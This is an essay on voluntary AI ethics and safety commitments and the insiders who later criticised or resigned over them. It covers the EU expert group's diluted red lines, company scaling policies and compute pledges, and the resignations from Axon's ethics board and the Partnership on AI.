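# Why people who helped write voluntary AI safety commitments later rejected them in public

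## What voluntary safety commitments are and who counts as an insider

A voluntary safety commitment is a published promise about the safety or ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) that no law required when it was made. Since 2018, technology companies, expert groups and industry bodies have issued many of them, from short lists of values to technical policies on when a company will stop training a model. Several people who wrote these commitments, or whose job was to carry them out, have since criticised them in public or resigned.

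*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021), a review of the early wave, cites a study of 36 prominent statements of AI principles in which the number rose from 2 in 2014 to 16 in 2018. Another count found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines worldwide by 2019, with more than a third from the United States and the United Kingdom and none from Africa or South America. Most endorsed the same few ideals, such as transparency, fairness and privacy. Green argues that these ideals were too abstract and too weakly enforced to change what companies did.

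Legislatures have since passed laws on some of the same subjects, but a commitment that began as voluntary can remain voluntary. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, still describes its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as a "voluntary framework" and addresses the requirements of statutes such as California's SB 53 in separate documents.

### Five forms of commitment

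Ethics principles are public statements of values, sometimes with a list of uses the company will refuse. On 7 June 2018 Google published seven objectives for its AI work and four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. The company was under pressure from its staff. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage, and that dozens had resigned. A red line is a use or development of AI that a text rules out without exception. Google's pledge on technologies likely to cause overall harm is not a red line, because the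 company kept the right to proceed with a risky technology if it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

Expert-group guidelines come from a panel that a public body appoints. On 8 April 2019, for example, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, with seven requirements and a checklist for developers. *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the Commission issued the same day, stressed that the guidelines created no new legal obligations. They become a commitment only when a company adopts them.

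A company that sets up an outside advisory board promises to consider the board's advice. Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later. The council's unpaid members were to meet four times a year and make recommendations that Google was free to ignore.

Resource pledges name an amount of money, staff or computing power. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, over the next four years. A number makes such a pledge easier to check than a commitment to a value like fairness, but only for someone who can see the company's records.

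The most elaborate form is the safety framework, a company document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic (2023) put the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens, with stricter security and release rules at each higher level. The stricter rules apply once a model reaches a capability threshold. One threshold for the third level was a 50 per cent success rate on a set of tasks that test whether a model can copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic committed to test for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that includes improvements in training methods as well as added hardware.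 It also committed to pause training if a model showed the warning signs before the safeguards were ready.

These forms of commitment overlap. Anthropic's 2023 policy repeated many of the promises that it and other companies had made to the White House that July, including one to publish a safety report with each significant new model. Anthropic called this report a model card at the time, but it is now usually called a system card.

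### Who writes the texts and who can change them

OpenAI listed Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever as authors on its 2023 pledge, and they were also to lead the team that would use the promised computing power. Anthropic modelled its policy on a framework that outsiders were then developing, namely the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration".

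The European text had 52 authors from universities, companies, trade unions and consumer and civil society organisations, and more than 500 commenters responded to the draft. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes the procedure in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group adopted the document by consensus so that no bloc could impose its views on the others. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead, but none did. A consensus rule also lets every bloc resist wording it dislikes, which invites dilution, the weakening of a commitment's wording before publication. However, Smuha writes that opinions on the most disputed points often did not divide by interest group, which complicates the picture of industry against the rest.

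After publication, the power to change a text usually stays with whoever issued it. Google declared in 2018 "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". The Commission planned for its experts to revise the guidelines in early 2020 and would decide any next steps itself. OpenAI's announcement contained no procedure for changing the pledge. Anthropic wrote a detailed revision clause, which lets a company change or withdraw its promise. Its board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to watch over the company's public mission, and the company had to publish the change before acting on it. Anthropic also foresaw a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. It had a fair reason for wanting such a clause in 2023, because it was writing rules for systems that nobody had yet built.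 It has used the clause freely, with nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them since February 2026.

That control is one reason for a company to prefer a promise to a law. A company can also publish a promise within weeks of a scandal, and it may hope its rivals will follow. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 announcement that wide adoption of such policies might start a "race to the top", in which firms compete on safety. Governments have their own reasons to prefer voluntary commitments. Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018) that ethics had become the "easy" or "soft" option for policymakers who were unable or unwilling to regulate. An expert group can finish its work in nine months, as the European one did, while legislation takes years. The Commission also expected a reputation for trustworthy AI to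 give European companies a competitive advantage.

Smuha argues that guidelines and law are compatible. She says that laws lag behind technology and that ethics can guide conduct they don't cover. She points out that in June 2019 the same 52 experts advised the Commission to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that significantly affect people's lives.

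### Ethics washing

The practice Wagner suspected is called ethics washing, which means using ethics texts or bodies to look responsible while avoiding binding rules. The term is modeled on "whitewashing" and "greenwashing", and most people now know it, according to *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* by the Oxford philosopher Harcourt (2026). Wagner credits it to Chris Marsden, a scholar of internet law, who used it at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018, nine days before Google published its principles. Later that year, writers at the MIT Media Lab proposed "machinewashing" for the same thing and gave Google's principles as an example. In April 2019, the Associated Press introduced the term to general readers in O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech titans declare AI ethics concerns* (2019).

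Writers disagree about whether ethics washing requires a bad motive. Smuha defines it as using adherence to ethical principles as a substitute for regulation, in order to prevent binding rules. In *When There's no Fun in Funding*, Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues focus mainly on whether ethicists have any influence. They describe firms and research projects that recruit ethicists whose conclusions then make no difference to the technology, and they concede that the term is still ill-defined.

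A company's motive is hard to prove, because one that wants to prevent a law may publish the same words as one that means well. Wagner's six minimum criteria instead concern what outsiders can observe. He argues that the makers of a serious commitment must involve the people it affects early and regularly, accept independent outside oversight, explain how they reach decisions, and base the commitment on a stable and justified list of standards. The commitment must not replace fundamental rights, and its makers must state what happens when it conflicts with the law. He found that both Google DeepMind's ethics work and the Commission's plans for guidelines fell short of these criteria.

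Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against dismissing ethics altogether because companies have misused the word. In the European case, a binding law, the AI Act of 2024, did follow the guidelines. This is evidence against the view that the guidelines replaced regulation, though they may still have delayed it.

### Drafters, insiders and repudiation

A drafter is someone publicly recorded as having helped write, negotiate or design the text of a commitment. Leike and Sutskever qualify as named authors, and Christiano qualifies as an outside designer. Insider is a wider term that covers drafters and any employee, board member or adviser whose work was to carry out or oversee a commitment. The Google workers who resigned over Project Maven in spring 2018 were not insiders in this sense, because they were protesting against a contract and Google had not yet published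 its principles.

A repudiation is a public statement in which an insider rejects a commitment. The insider may be rejecting any of four things, and each requires different evidence.

An insider may reject the text of a commitment because it is vague or leaves something out. Comparing drafts can show whether the wording was weakened and sometimes who wanted that. Another insider may think the text is sound but object to how the company or government kept it. The dispute over OpenAI's pledge is of this second kind. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work, that the company never gave the team the computing power it had promised. Two ethicists from the European expert group made a related complaint in 2020, writing in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.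 The evidence for objections about how a commitment was kept is in budgets, internal records and audits.

Criticism of a commitment's design concerns who judges compliance, how easily the company can revise the terms, and whether the promise depends on what rivals do. A unilateral commitment holds regardless of competitors, and a conditional one binds a company only if its rivals do the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company's 2023 policy as unilateral. Which kind can survive competition depends on incentives, and a company can fully keep a promise that is badly designed. The broadest criticism is that voluntary promises don't work, however well they are drafted, and that only law will. Establishing that requires comparisons across companies and with other industries, not just one broken promise.

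The same person may hold several of these views, and in some cases it is doubtful whether a statement is a repudiation. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the European expert group, called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted under the title *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He also called them the best in the world. Times Higher Education (2019), in *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation*, likewise reported his view that the text had "no real normative substance" but that nothing better existed. Metzinger helped draft the guidelines. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, recalls preparing passages with him that did not reach the final version. Metzinger's statement counts as a repudiation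 of the text, because he could think the guidelines bad and still rank them above the little competition they had in 2019. But he signed when he could have dissented, so it would be wrong to count him as someone who thought them worthless.

The second doubtful case is a designer who disowns a promise but defends the company that drops it, as Holden Karnofsky, one of the designers of Anthropic's policy, does. In the 2026 version, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It therefore says it "cannot commit" unilaterally to its recommendations for the whole industry, and it makes some promises conditional on competitors. A designer who agrees has rejected the original design but has no quarrel with his company. His complaint is the opposite of Metzinger's, because he holds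 that the old promise asked too much of one firm acting alone. That view also suits the firm, which is a reason to examine the argument on its merits.

An employee who resigns with a warning about the dangers of AI but mentions no commitment has not repudiated one, even if the employee's job was to carry out a safety framework. The warning is evidence of what a well-placed person feared, but it would be guesswork to infer a verdict on a particular document from it. The employee may also have had other reasons for not mentioning a commitment. In a 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. If the employee later names a promise and rejects it, in testimony or an interview, that later statement is the repudiation.

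### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | Statement on AI by the European Commission's standing ethics advisers |
| April 2018 | OpenAI's Charter |
| June 2018 | Google's AI Principles; first meeting of the European expert group |
| December 2018 | Draft of the European ethics guidelines |
| March–April 2019 | Announcement and dissolution of Google's external advisory council |
| April 2019 | Final European guidelines; Metzinger's article |
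| February 2020 | European Commission's White Paper on AI |
| July 2023 | OpenAI's computing pledge; White House voluntary commitments |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first version |
| May 2024 | Departures of Sutskever and Leike from OpenAI; Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's policy, version 2.0 |
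| February 2025 | Google's removal of its list of applications it will not pursue |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, second version |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |

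## The EU ethics guidelines: draft and final texts compared

The dilution of the European guidelines is unusually well documented. The experts published a draft halfway through their work, an earlier version leaked, and several members later described the negotiations to journalists. In less than a year, a list of uses of AI that "should not happen" in the EU became a list of "critical concerns". The documents show roughly when the wording changed, but it is harder to establish who wanted it changed, and this seems to vary by passage.

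### The expert group and its timetable

The European Commission published a call for experts on 9 March 2018 and set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI that June. The Commission wanted a balance of gender, age and geographic origin. According to Smuha, the 52 members came from 28 countries and 44 per cent were women. The Commission asked them to write ethics guidelines for those who build and use AI, and to recommend policies and investments to European institutions and governments. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive who sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, chaired the group.

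Critics objected early to how many seats business held. According to slides that Metzinger showed at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019, the group had 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, and only four members were philosophers. *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta that the research group AlgorithmWatch published in English, counted lobby associations together with companies and arrived at 26, exactly half of the members. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also counted 26 business representatives, but in a group of 56 with only six civil society organisations. The higher total may include replacements, since the European Trade Union Confederation got its seat only when an affiliated union gave one up. EUobserver also reported, from internal documents, that the Commission had at first planned for more civil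 society experts and fewer corporate ones.

The members had six months to produce a draft and three more to revise it. Smuha writes that the deadline drew heavy criticism, including from within the group. The members had hoped to test their checklist for developers on a few real cases before releasing it, but ran out of time.

The experts published the draft on 18 December 2018. The European Commission's consultation closed on 1 February 2019, according to its web page for the draft, *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, complained that the draft's negative tone could put European students off careers in AI. By contrast, the European Humanist Federation noted in its *EHF comments on EU ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence* that the chapter on critical concerns was the one the experts could not agree on, and hoped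 that members with "strong economic incentives" would not weaken the result.

### From red lines to critical concerns

The most important change came before the High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). Freshfields, a law firm that took part in the group's workshops, reported that an earlier leaked draft contained a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", an open-ended list of applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the published draft, the corresponding section is called "Critical concerns raised by AI". The experts admitted at the start of the section that they had not agreed how far the listed uses raised concerns, and they asked the public for advice.

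The December section covers identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, mass scoring of citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. The experts attached conditions to most of these instead of ruling them out. They wrote that large-scale scoring of people's "moral personality" by public authorities endangers freedom and autonomy, "especially when" authorities use it disproportionately or without a legitimate purpose, so a government could defend its own scheme as proportionate. On weapons, they supported a European Parliament resolution calling for a common legally binding position, but added that such weapons can reduce collateral damage. They were firmest on AI that passes for human, writing that a person "always has to know" whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, and that developers must make sure of it.

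One flat prohibition survived in a different chapter of the December draft. Under citizens' rights, the experts wrote that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". The April text has no such sentence and instead notes that AI could harm citizens' rights and that these rights need safeguarding. The wording therefore weakened at least twice, once before and once after the public consultation.

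| Subject | December 2018 draft | April 2019 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Heading for the most troubling uses | "Critical concerns", with a note that members disagreed about them | "Critical concerns", next to examples of AI's benefits |
| Scoring of citizens | "Never" systematic scoring by government; in another chapter, mass scoring "endangers" freedom | No "never"; scoring needs a clear justification and must be proportionate and fair |
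| Conflicts between principles | "No set way" to deal with them | Some rights are absolute; if no acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form |
| Long-term risks | A subsection that names three examples and explains each | A short paragraph, with the examples in a footnote |
| Law and ethics | Combined in a single component, "ethical purpose" | Separate components, "lawful" and "ethical" |

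The discussion of long-term risks lost the most text. In the December draft, the experts had named three: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that form and act on their own moral judgements), and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. They thought all three very unlikely for now but potentially very harmful, and recommended spending money to reduce the uncertainty. They explained in footnotes that conscious machines might suffer in large numbers and might need rights, and that a self-improving system might drift away from human values even if its designers had built them in carefully.

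Klöver and Fanta reported that this section had "disappeared completely" from the final version apart from a hint in a footnote. That slightly overstates the change, because the April guidelines keep a paragraph on potential longer-term concerns and recommend assessing them regularly. But they name the three concerns only in the footnote, with the remark that many consider them unrealistic, and drop the explanations of what could go wrong.

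Some of the April wording is stronger than the draft's. Commenters had asked what to do when principles conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs. Smuha points out that it describes certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and tells developers not to proceed with a system in a form that has no ethically acceptable trade-off. Metzinger's statement to Klöver and Fanta that there were "no more non-negotiable ethical principles" in the document was therefore wrong if taken literally. He was more exact in his slides of 19 March, where he wrote that no non-negotiable red lines remained "any more", though there could still be situations without an acceptable trade-off.

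A red line prohibits a specific use of AI, so an outsider can check whether a company has crossed it. When guidelines assert only an absolute right to dignity, without specifying prohibited uses, the company that wants to sell a facial recognition system also decides whether the system violates anyone's dignity.

### Who wanted the wording changed

Comparing drafts can prove that wording weakened and narrow down when, but it cannot identify who asked for a change or why. A lobbyist protecting a market might strike out a ban, but so might a lawyer who finds it too vague to apply or a committee that has to finish by March. The evidence for why the text changed is the testimony of people who were present.

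Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining the red lines. They held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry representatives then pressed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Three years later, Metzinger told EUobserver that Ala-Pietilä had instructed him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry representatives had threatened to leave the group if the word stayed in.

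Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, supported his account. She told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Digitaleurope's members were national trade bodies and 65 large companies, including Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta and did not respond to EUobserver's request.

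The two accounts are fairly good evidence because they come from members with different employers and constituencies who agree on the main point. Metzinger also made his complaint in the European Parliament about three weeks before the guidelines came out, so he did not invent it in hindsight. But both members wanted red lines and lost the argument, neither published minutes or emails to support the claim, and the account of an ultimatum came years after the event. Bergmann's part also makes it harder to describe industry as a united bloc, since one of the two people asked to draw up the prohibitions worked for a company.

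The consensus rule helps explain how a threat to leave could work. Members were to vote only if consensus failed, and the 26 business representatives together could then have blocked a simple majority. The Commission also needed companies' support because it hoped they would apply the guidelines voluntarily, and a walkout would have damaged the project before it began. The easiest way to settle such a dispute is to find wording that nobody dislikes enough to leave over. "Concern" meets that test because a company can accept that its product raises concerns and still sell it.

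Advocates of red lines could also have threatened to leave. A dissenting opinion from Metzinger would have recorded his objections but not restored the deleted words.

The same pressure came from academics over the long-term risks. According to Klöver and Fanta, the people who threatened to withdraw over that section were the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Smuha confirms that this was the most disputed subject, and that members debated it until the last hour of their last meeting. She gives two examples of disputes that cut across interest groups. One is artificial general intelligence, and the other is the principle of beneficence, or doing good, which was in the December draft but is not among the four principles of the final text. The red lines are not one of her examples, so her account does not contradict Pachl's.

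EUobserver found that Floridi's research laboratory at Oxford received funding from Google and Microsoft. Floridi replied that he did all his research and advisory work with full academic freedom. The funding does not show that he held his view of long-term risks on a company's behalf, and an academic in 2019 could easily have regarded machine consciousness as science fiction without being paid to. In *Applied ethics*, Metzinger (2025) blames both "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" for dismissing artificial consciousness when the guidelines came out, and says the subject is now "everywhere".

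Towards the end of the group's work, Haggstrom prepared passages with Metzinger that went unused. They confirm that the group turned down text Metzinger wanted, but do not show who rejected it.

### What Metzinger objected to and what he kept

Metzinger ranked the guidelines above any others in the world, but he also called them "a compromise of which I am not proud" in a newspaper article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The two judgements concern different parts of the guidelines. In a passage that Haggstrom quotes, Metzinger calls their legal basis in European values "excellent" and the abstract principles "at least acceptable", but he thought the substance had been "destroyed" at the level of long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. The drafts support his criticism on long-term risks and concrete applications. Between December and April, the general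 statements about rights became clearer, but those about particular technologies became weaker.

He also thought the idea of trustworthy AI was "conceptual nonsense", an objection that no change of wording could have met. He argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that a dishonest government with reliable AI will do harm more efficiently. Other commenters said much the same about the draft. The group responded with a paragraph explaining that the term covers the people and processes around a system as well as the system itself. This answers the objection about language but does less to answer the one about dishonest governments, since the guidelines are voluntary.

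### How members and officials defended the guidelines

Smuha considers much of the criticism misdirected. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and an expert group cannot make law, so in her view anyone who wanted binding rules should have complained to the Commission. She also describes how the group dealt with the suspicion of ethics washing. Commenters had noticed that the draft blurred legal and ethical duties, which could make obeying the law look optional. A small legal task force revised the text to remove that impression. As a result, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists "lawful" as the first of three components, ahead of "ethical" and "robust".

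Others defended the group itself. Bonefeld-Dahl said its members came from all types of backgrounds. An EU spokesperson told EUobserver that there were few ethicists because the group's work "didn't only focus on ethics". This was a fair description of the group's whole mandate but an odd defence, since its first task was to write ethics guidelines. On the day of publication, the European Commission reported that stakeholders had overall welcomed the practical nature of the guidelines.

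Even critics such as Klöver and Fanta found the text "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier codes. For instance, developers should assess a technology's effects on fundamental rights before they build it, and people should be able to demand an explanation when an AI system has a decisive effect on their lives. Metzinger's phrase "deliberately vague" fits the passages on forbidden uses better than the chapters on method.

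Pachl mainly complained that voluntary guidelines were "far too little" and that the debate should be about legislation. She and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for drafting the group's proposals on regulation. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group had suspended that work in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. The voluntary text thus delayed work on binding rules, but only briefly. The December draft had promised the policy recommendations for May 2019, and the group published them on 26 June.

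A second dispute began in February 2020, when the Commission published its White Paper on AI, a first outline of future legislation. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna and a member of the group, responded with Metzinger in Tagesspiegel Background. They complained that the Commission had not waited for the experts' final results and had left them to learn about the White Paper from the press. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

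They welcomed the plan to check AI products before sale and called the mention of "mental safety risks" truly innovative. But they argued that the checks should not apply only to high-risk sectors, because software easily moves from one sector to another. They also noticed that autonomous weapons were missing and asked whether the arms industry had intervened, but offered no evidence that it had. By 2020, Metzinger was rejecting the guidelines, which he thought his colleagues had weakened, and criticizing the Commission for neglecting the advice that remained in them.

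### The later policy recommendations

In June 2019, two and a half months after the guidelines, the same experts recommended an outright ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* lists this ban first among its most eye-catching proposals. ALLAI is a Dutch organisation whose founders include two members of the group, Dignum and Catelijne Muller, who were "proud" to have contributed to the recommendations. The experts also warned that pervasive AI surveillance would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels" (quoted in VentureBeat, 2019).

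Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat in the group, applauded the ban and the request for specific criteria for red lines, but thought the document's overriding aim was to spread AI as fast as possible, at the expense of precautions. According to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019), Metzinger and Access Now's representative, Fanny Hidvegi, publicly condemned the recommendations. The experts had balanced the proposed ban with a general warning against "prescriptive regulation", according to IIEA's *An EU Approach to AI*. Pachl, who had helped lead the drafting, later told EUobserver that the advice on regulation had ended up "rather watered-down".

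Still, the ban on scoring reappeared within three months of the guidelines' publication, in a document addressed to lawmakers. Defenders of the group can argue that it only moved its red lines to a more suitable document. That argument can be tested against Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the practices the EU prohibits.

### The red lines and Article 5 of the AI Act

As adopted in 2024, Article 5 prohibited eight practices. Of these, social scoring is the closest match to the red lines Metzinger described. The Act forbids anyone to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. The ban covers companies as well as public authorities, so it is broader than the sentence the experts deleted after December 2018. But it is narrower in that the deleted sentence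 ruled out systematic scoring by government whatever its consequences.

Article 5 bans police from identifying people in public places in real time by their faces or other bodily features, except to search for missing persons and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent attack or threat to life, or to find suspects of listed serious offences. It does not prohibit identifying people afterwards from recorded footage. The ban goes well beyond a "concern", but it has too many exceptions to be a red line in the strict sense.

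Article 5 does not prohibit the other two uses on Metzinger's list, covert AI and autonomous weapons. For covert AI, a separate article requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, which is close to the proposal in the December draft. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Article 5 also does not prohibit any of the long-term developments listed in the draft, although other parts of the Act place duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models.

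The match is too loose to show that the group's red lines became the EU's prohibitions. Article 5 also bans practices that Metzinger did not give as examples, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Boing Boing had found the June 2019 recommendations on that subject "maddeningly vague". Access Now and others were campaigning for red lines at the same time, so the ban on scoring had several possible sources. The group's influence is easier to trace in the rest of the Act. EUobserver reported that the Commission used five of the guidelines' seven requirements in its 2021 proposal and left out environmental and social well-being, which it considered "too vague for a legal act".

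The experts probably helped bring about a law with some real prohibitions, which counts against the harshest judgments of their work. But the prohibitions did not apply until February 2025. For almost six years before that, a company could adopt the guidelines in full without promising to stay out of any of the four areas. In April 2019 Metzinger wrote that, realistically, only the next Commission could draw convincing red lines, and that Commission went on to propose the AI Act.

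### The 2025 Code of Practice

The AI Act led to another voluntary text, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks). Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. According to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, 13 experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, which had more than 1,000 participants. Companies no longer made up half of the group that had to agree on the wording.

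Participants nevertheless made complaints like those of 2019. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, alleged that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access to the drafting. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers Council says she asked for a full list of participants but never received one. She wrote down names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. Participants also had little time to comment on drafts, and sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it.

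These complaints resemble Pachl's about the balance of the expert group, but they come from people consulted on the code, not from any of the 13 experts who led its drafting. They are therefore weaker evidence than the testimony of Metzinger, who was directly responsible for the disputed passage. They also concern access and procedure, so to show that the companies' access weakened the code, the campaigners would have to link it to particular changes between the drafts, as Metzinger and Pachl did for the words "red lines". Governments also put pressure on the code. CADE reports that the United States opposed it as hostile to innovation.

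## Resignations from advisory boards and the rewriting of Google's AI Principles

Members of the EU expert group could change the group's text by threatening to leave, because the Commission wanted a document that everyone would sign. Outside advisers to a company seldom have that leverage, because the company can usually launch a product without their approval and decides whether to keep the advisory body.

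### Axon's ethics board

Axon, an American company, makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras. Its AI Ethics Board consisted of 12 academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials who reviewed planned products. They could not stop a product, but Axon had promised to consult them.

For several years Axon often took the advice of the ethics board members who later resigned. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) cites Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media as examples of their influence. The members also valued seeing what a police supplier was planning, because they could then warn legislators and the public.

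Axon's advisory board spent more than a year considering a proposal for a drone that carries a Taser. In spring 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a narrow pilot study, in which police would have used the drone only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible pilot study would need.

On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan. It wanted to install Taser drones in schools and other public places, where AI-powered surveillance would activate them. The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings. The board's chair, law professor Barry Friedman, said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had "begged" Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith,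 not to go public without consulting the board.

Fortune (2022) reported Smith's argument that the only workable response to a mass shooter today is another person with a gun. According to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), he denied exploiting the shootings and said the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety.

Nine members resigned on 6 June. They wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time, they said, Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them and proposed the kind of constant surveillance they had opposed for years. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine who left must have supported it, which means the dispute was about more than whether police should ever have such a drone.

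Axon halted the project as the resignations became public. Of the resignations from advisory bodies described here, these are the most likely to have changed a product decision, but the change was only partial. In April 2023 Axon wrote that it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" payloads, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. That September a spokesman told The Markup that the company was still exploring the Taser drone but had nothing for sale.

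Axon also replaced the board with a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon says the council is independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it, and it advises on "a limited number of products per year". The Markup found no public reports or operating principles for the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports no longer seemed to be there. In January 2023, the former members published their own report on the drone. They recommended that any use require local lawmakers' approval and that a human make every decision to use force.

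The nine members were insiders because they oversaw Axon's conduct, but nothing in their statement suggests that they drafted the company's promises. They jointly objected to how Axon kept its commitment to consult them. One of them, the law professor Ryan Calo, later went further, telling The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop".

### The Partnership on AI

Microsoft, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. Universities, charities and campaign groups could also join. Members discussed good practice and issued joint recommendations, but the Partnership could not make companies follow them.

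Access Now, which also had a seat in the EU expert group, was a member of the Partnership on AI for about a year. It joined with modest expectations, describing ethical principles in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* as "only a first step" that needed binding safeguards.

Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, though no single event prompted it to leave. In its letter, it wrote that civil society had an ever smaller role in the Partnership. It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which the Partnership could hardly recommend while its members held "radically differing views". VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) reported that the group thought the Partnership was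 unlikely to change its stance.

There is no sign that the resignation changed any company's policy. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had already stopped or suspended sales of facial recognition to American police in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. Companies in the Partnership could therefore act quickly on facial recognition under public pressure. Access Now complained that a year of meetings had not had a similar effect, although it also thanked the Partnership for "a good learning experience".

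*The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), Rodrigo Ochigame's article in The Intercept, describes how the Partnership wrote its recommendations. Ochigame had worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, which was also a member of the Partnership. The article recounts a dispute over a Californian bill that would have expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. In November 2018, the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement on the subject. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such tools altogether, because the tools rely on records of arrests and convictions that reflect biased policing. The draft instead listed minimum requirements for using them responsibly.

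After the criticism, the staff added a sentence to the final version noting that many experts thought nobody could justly be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this a "meek concession" and points out that it did not hurt the large member companies, since none of them sold these tools. The researchers urged Ito to leave the Partnership and put the money into other groups. Ito agreed with much of their criticism and wrote to a billionaire investor that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab stayed.

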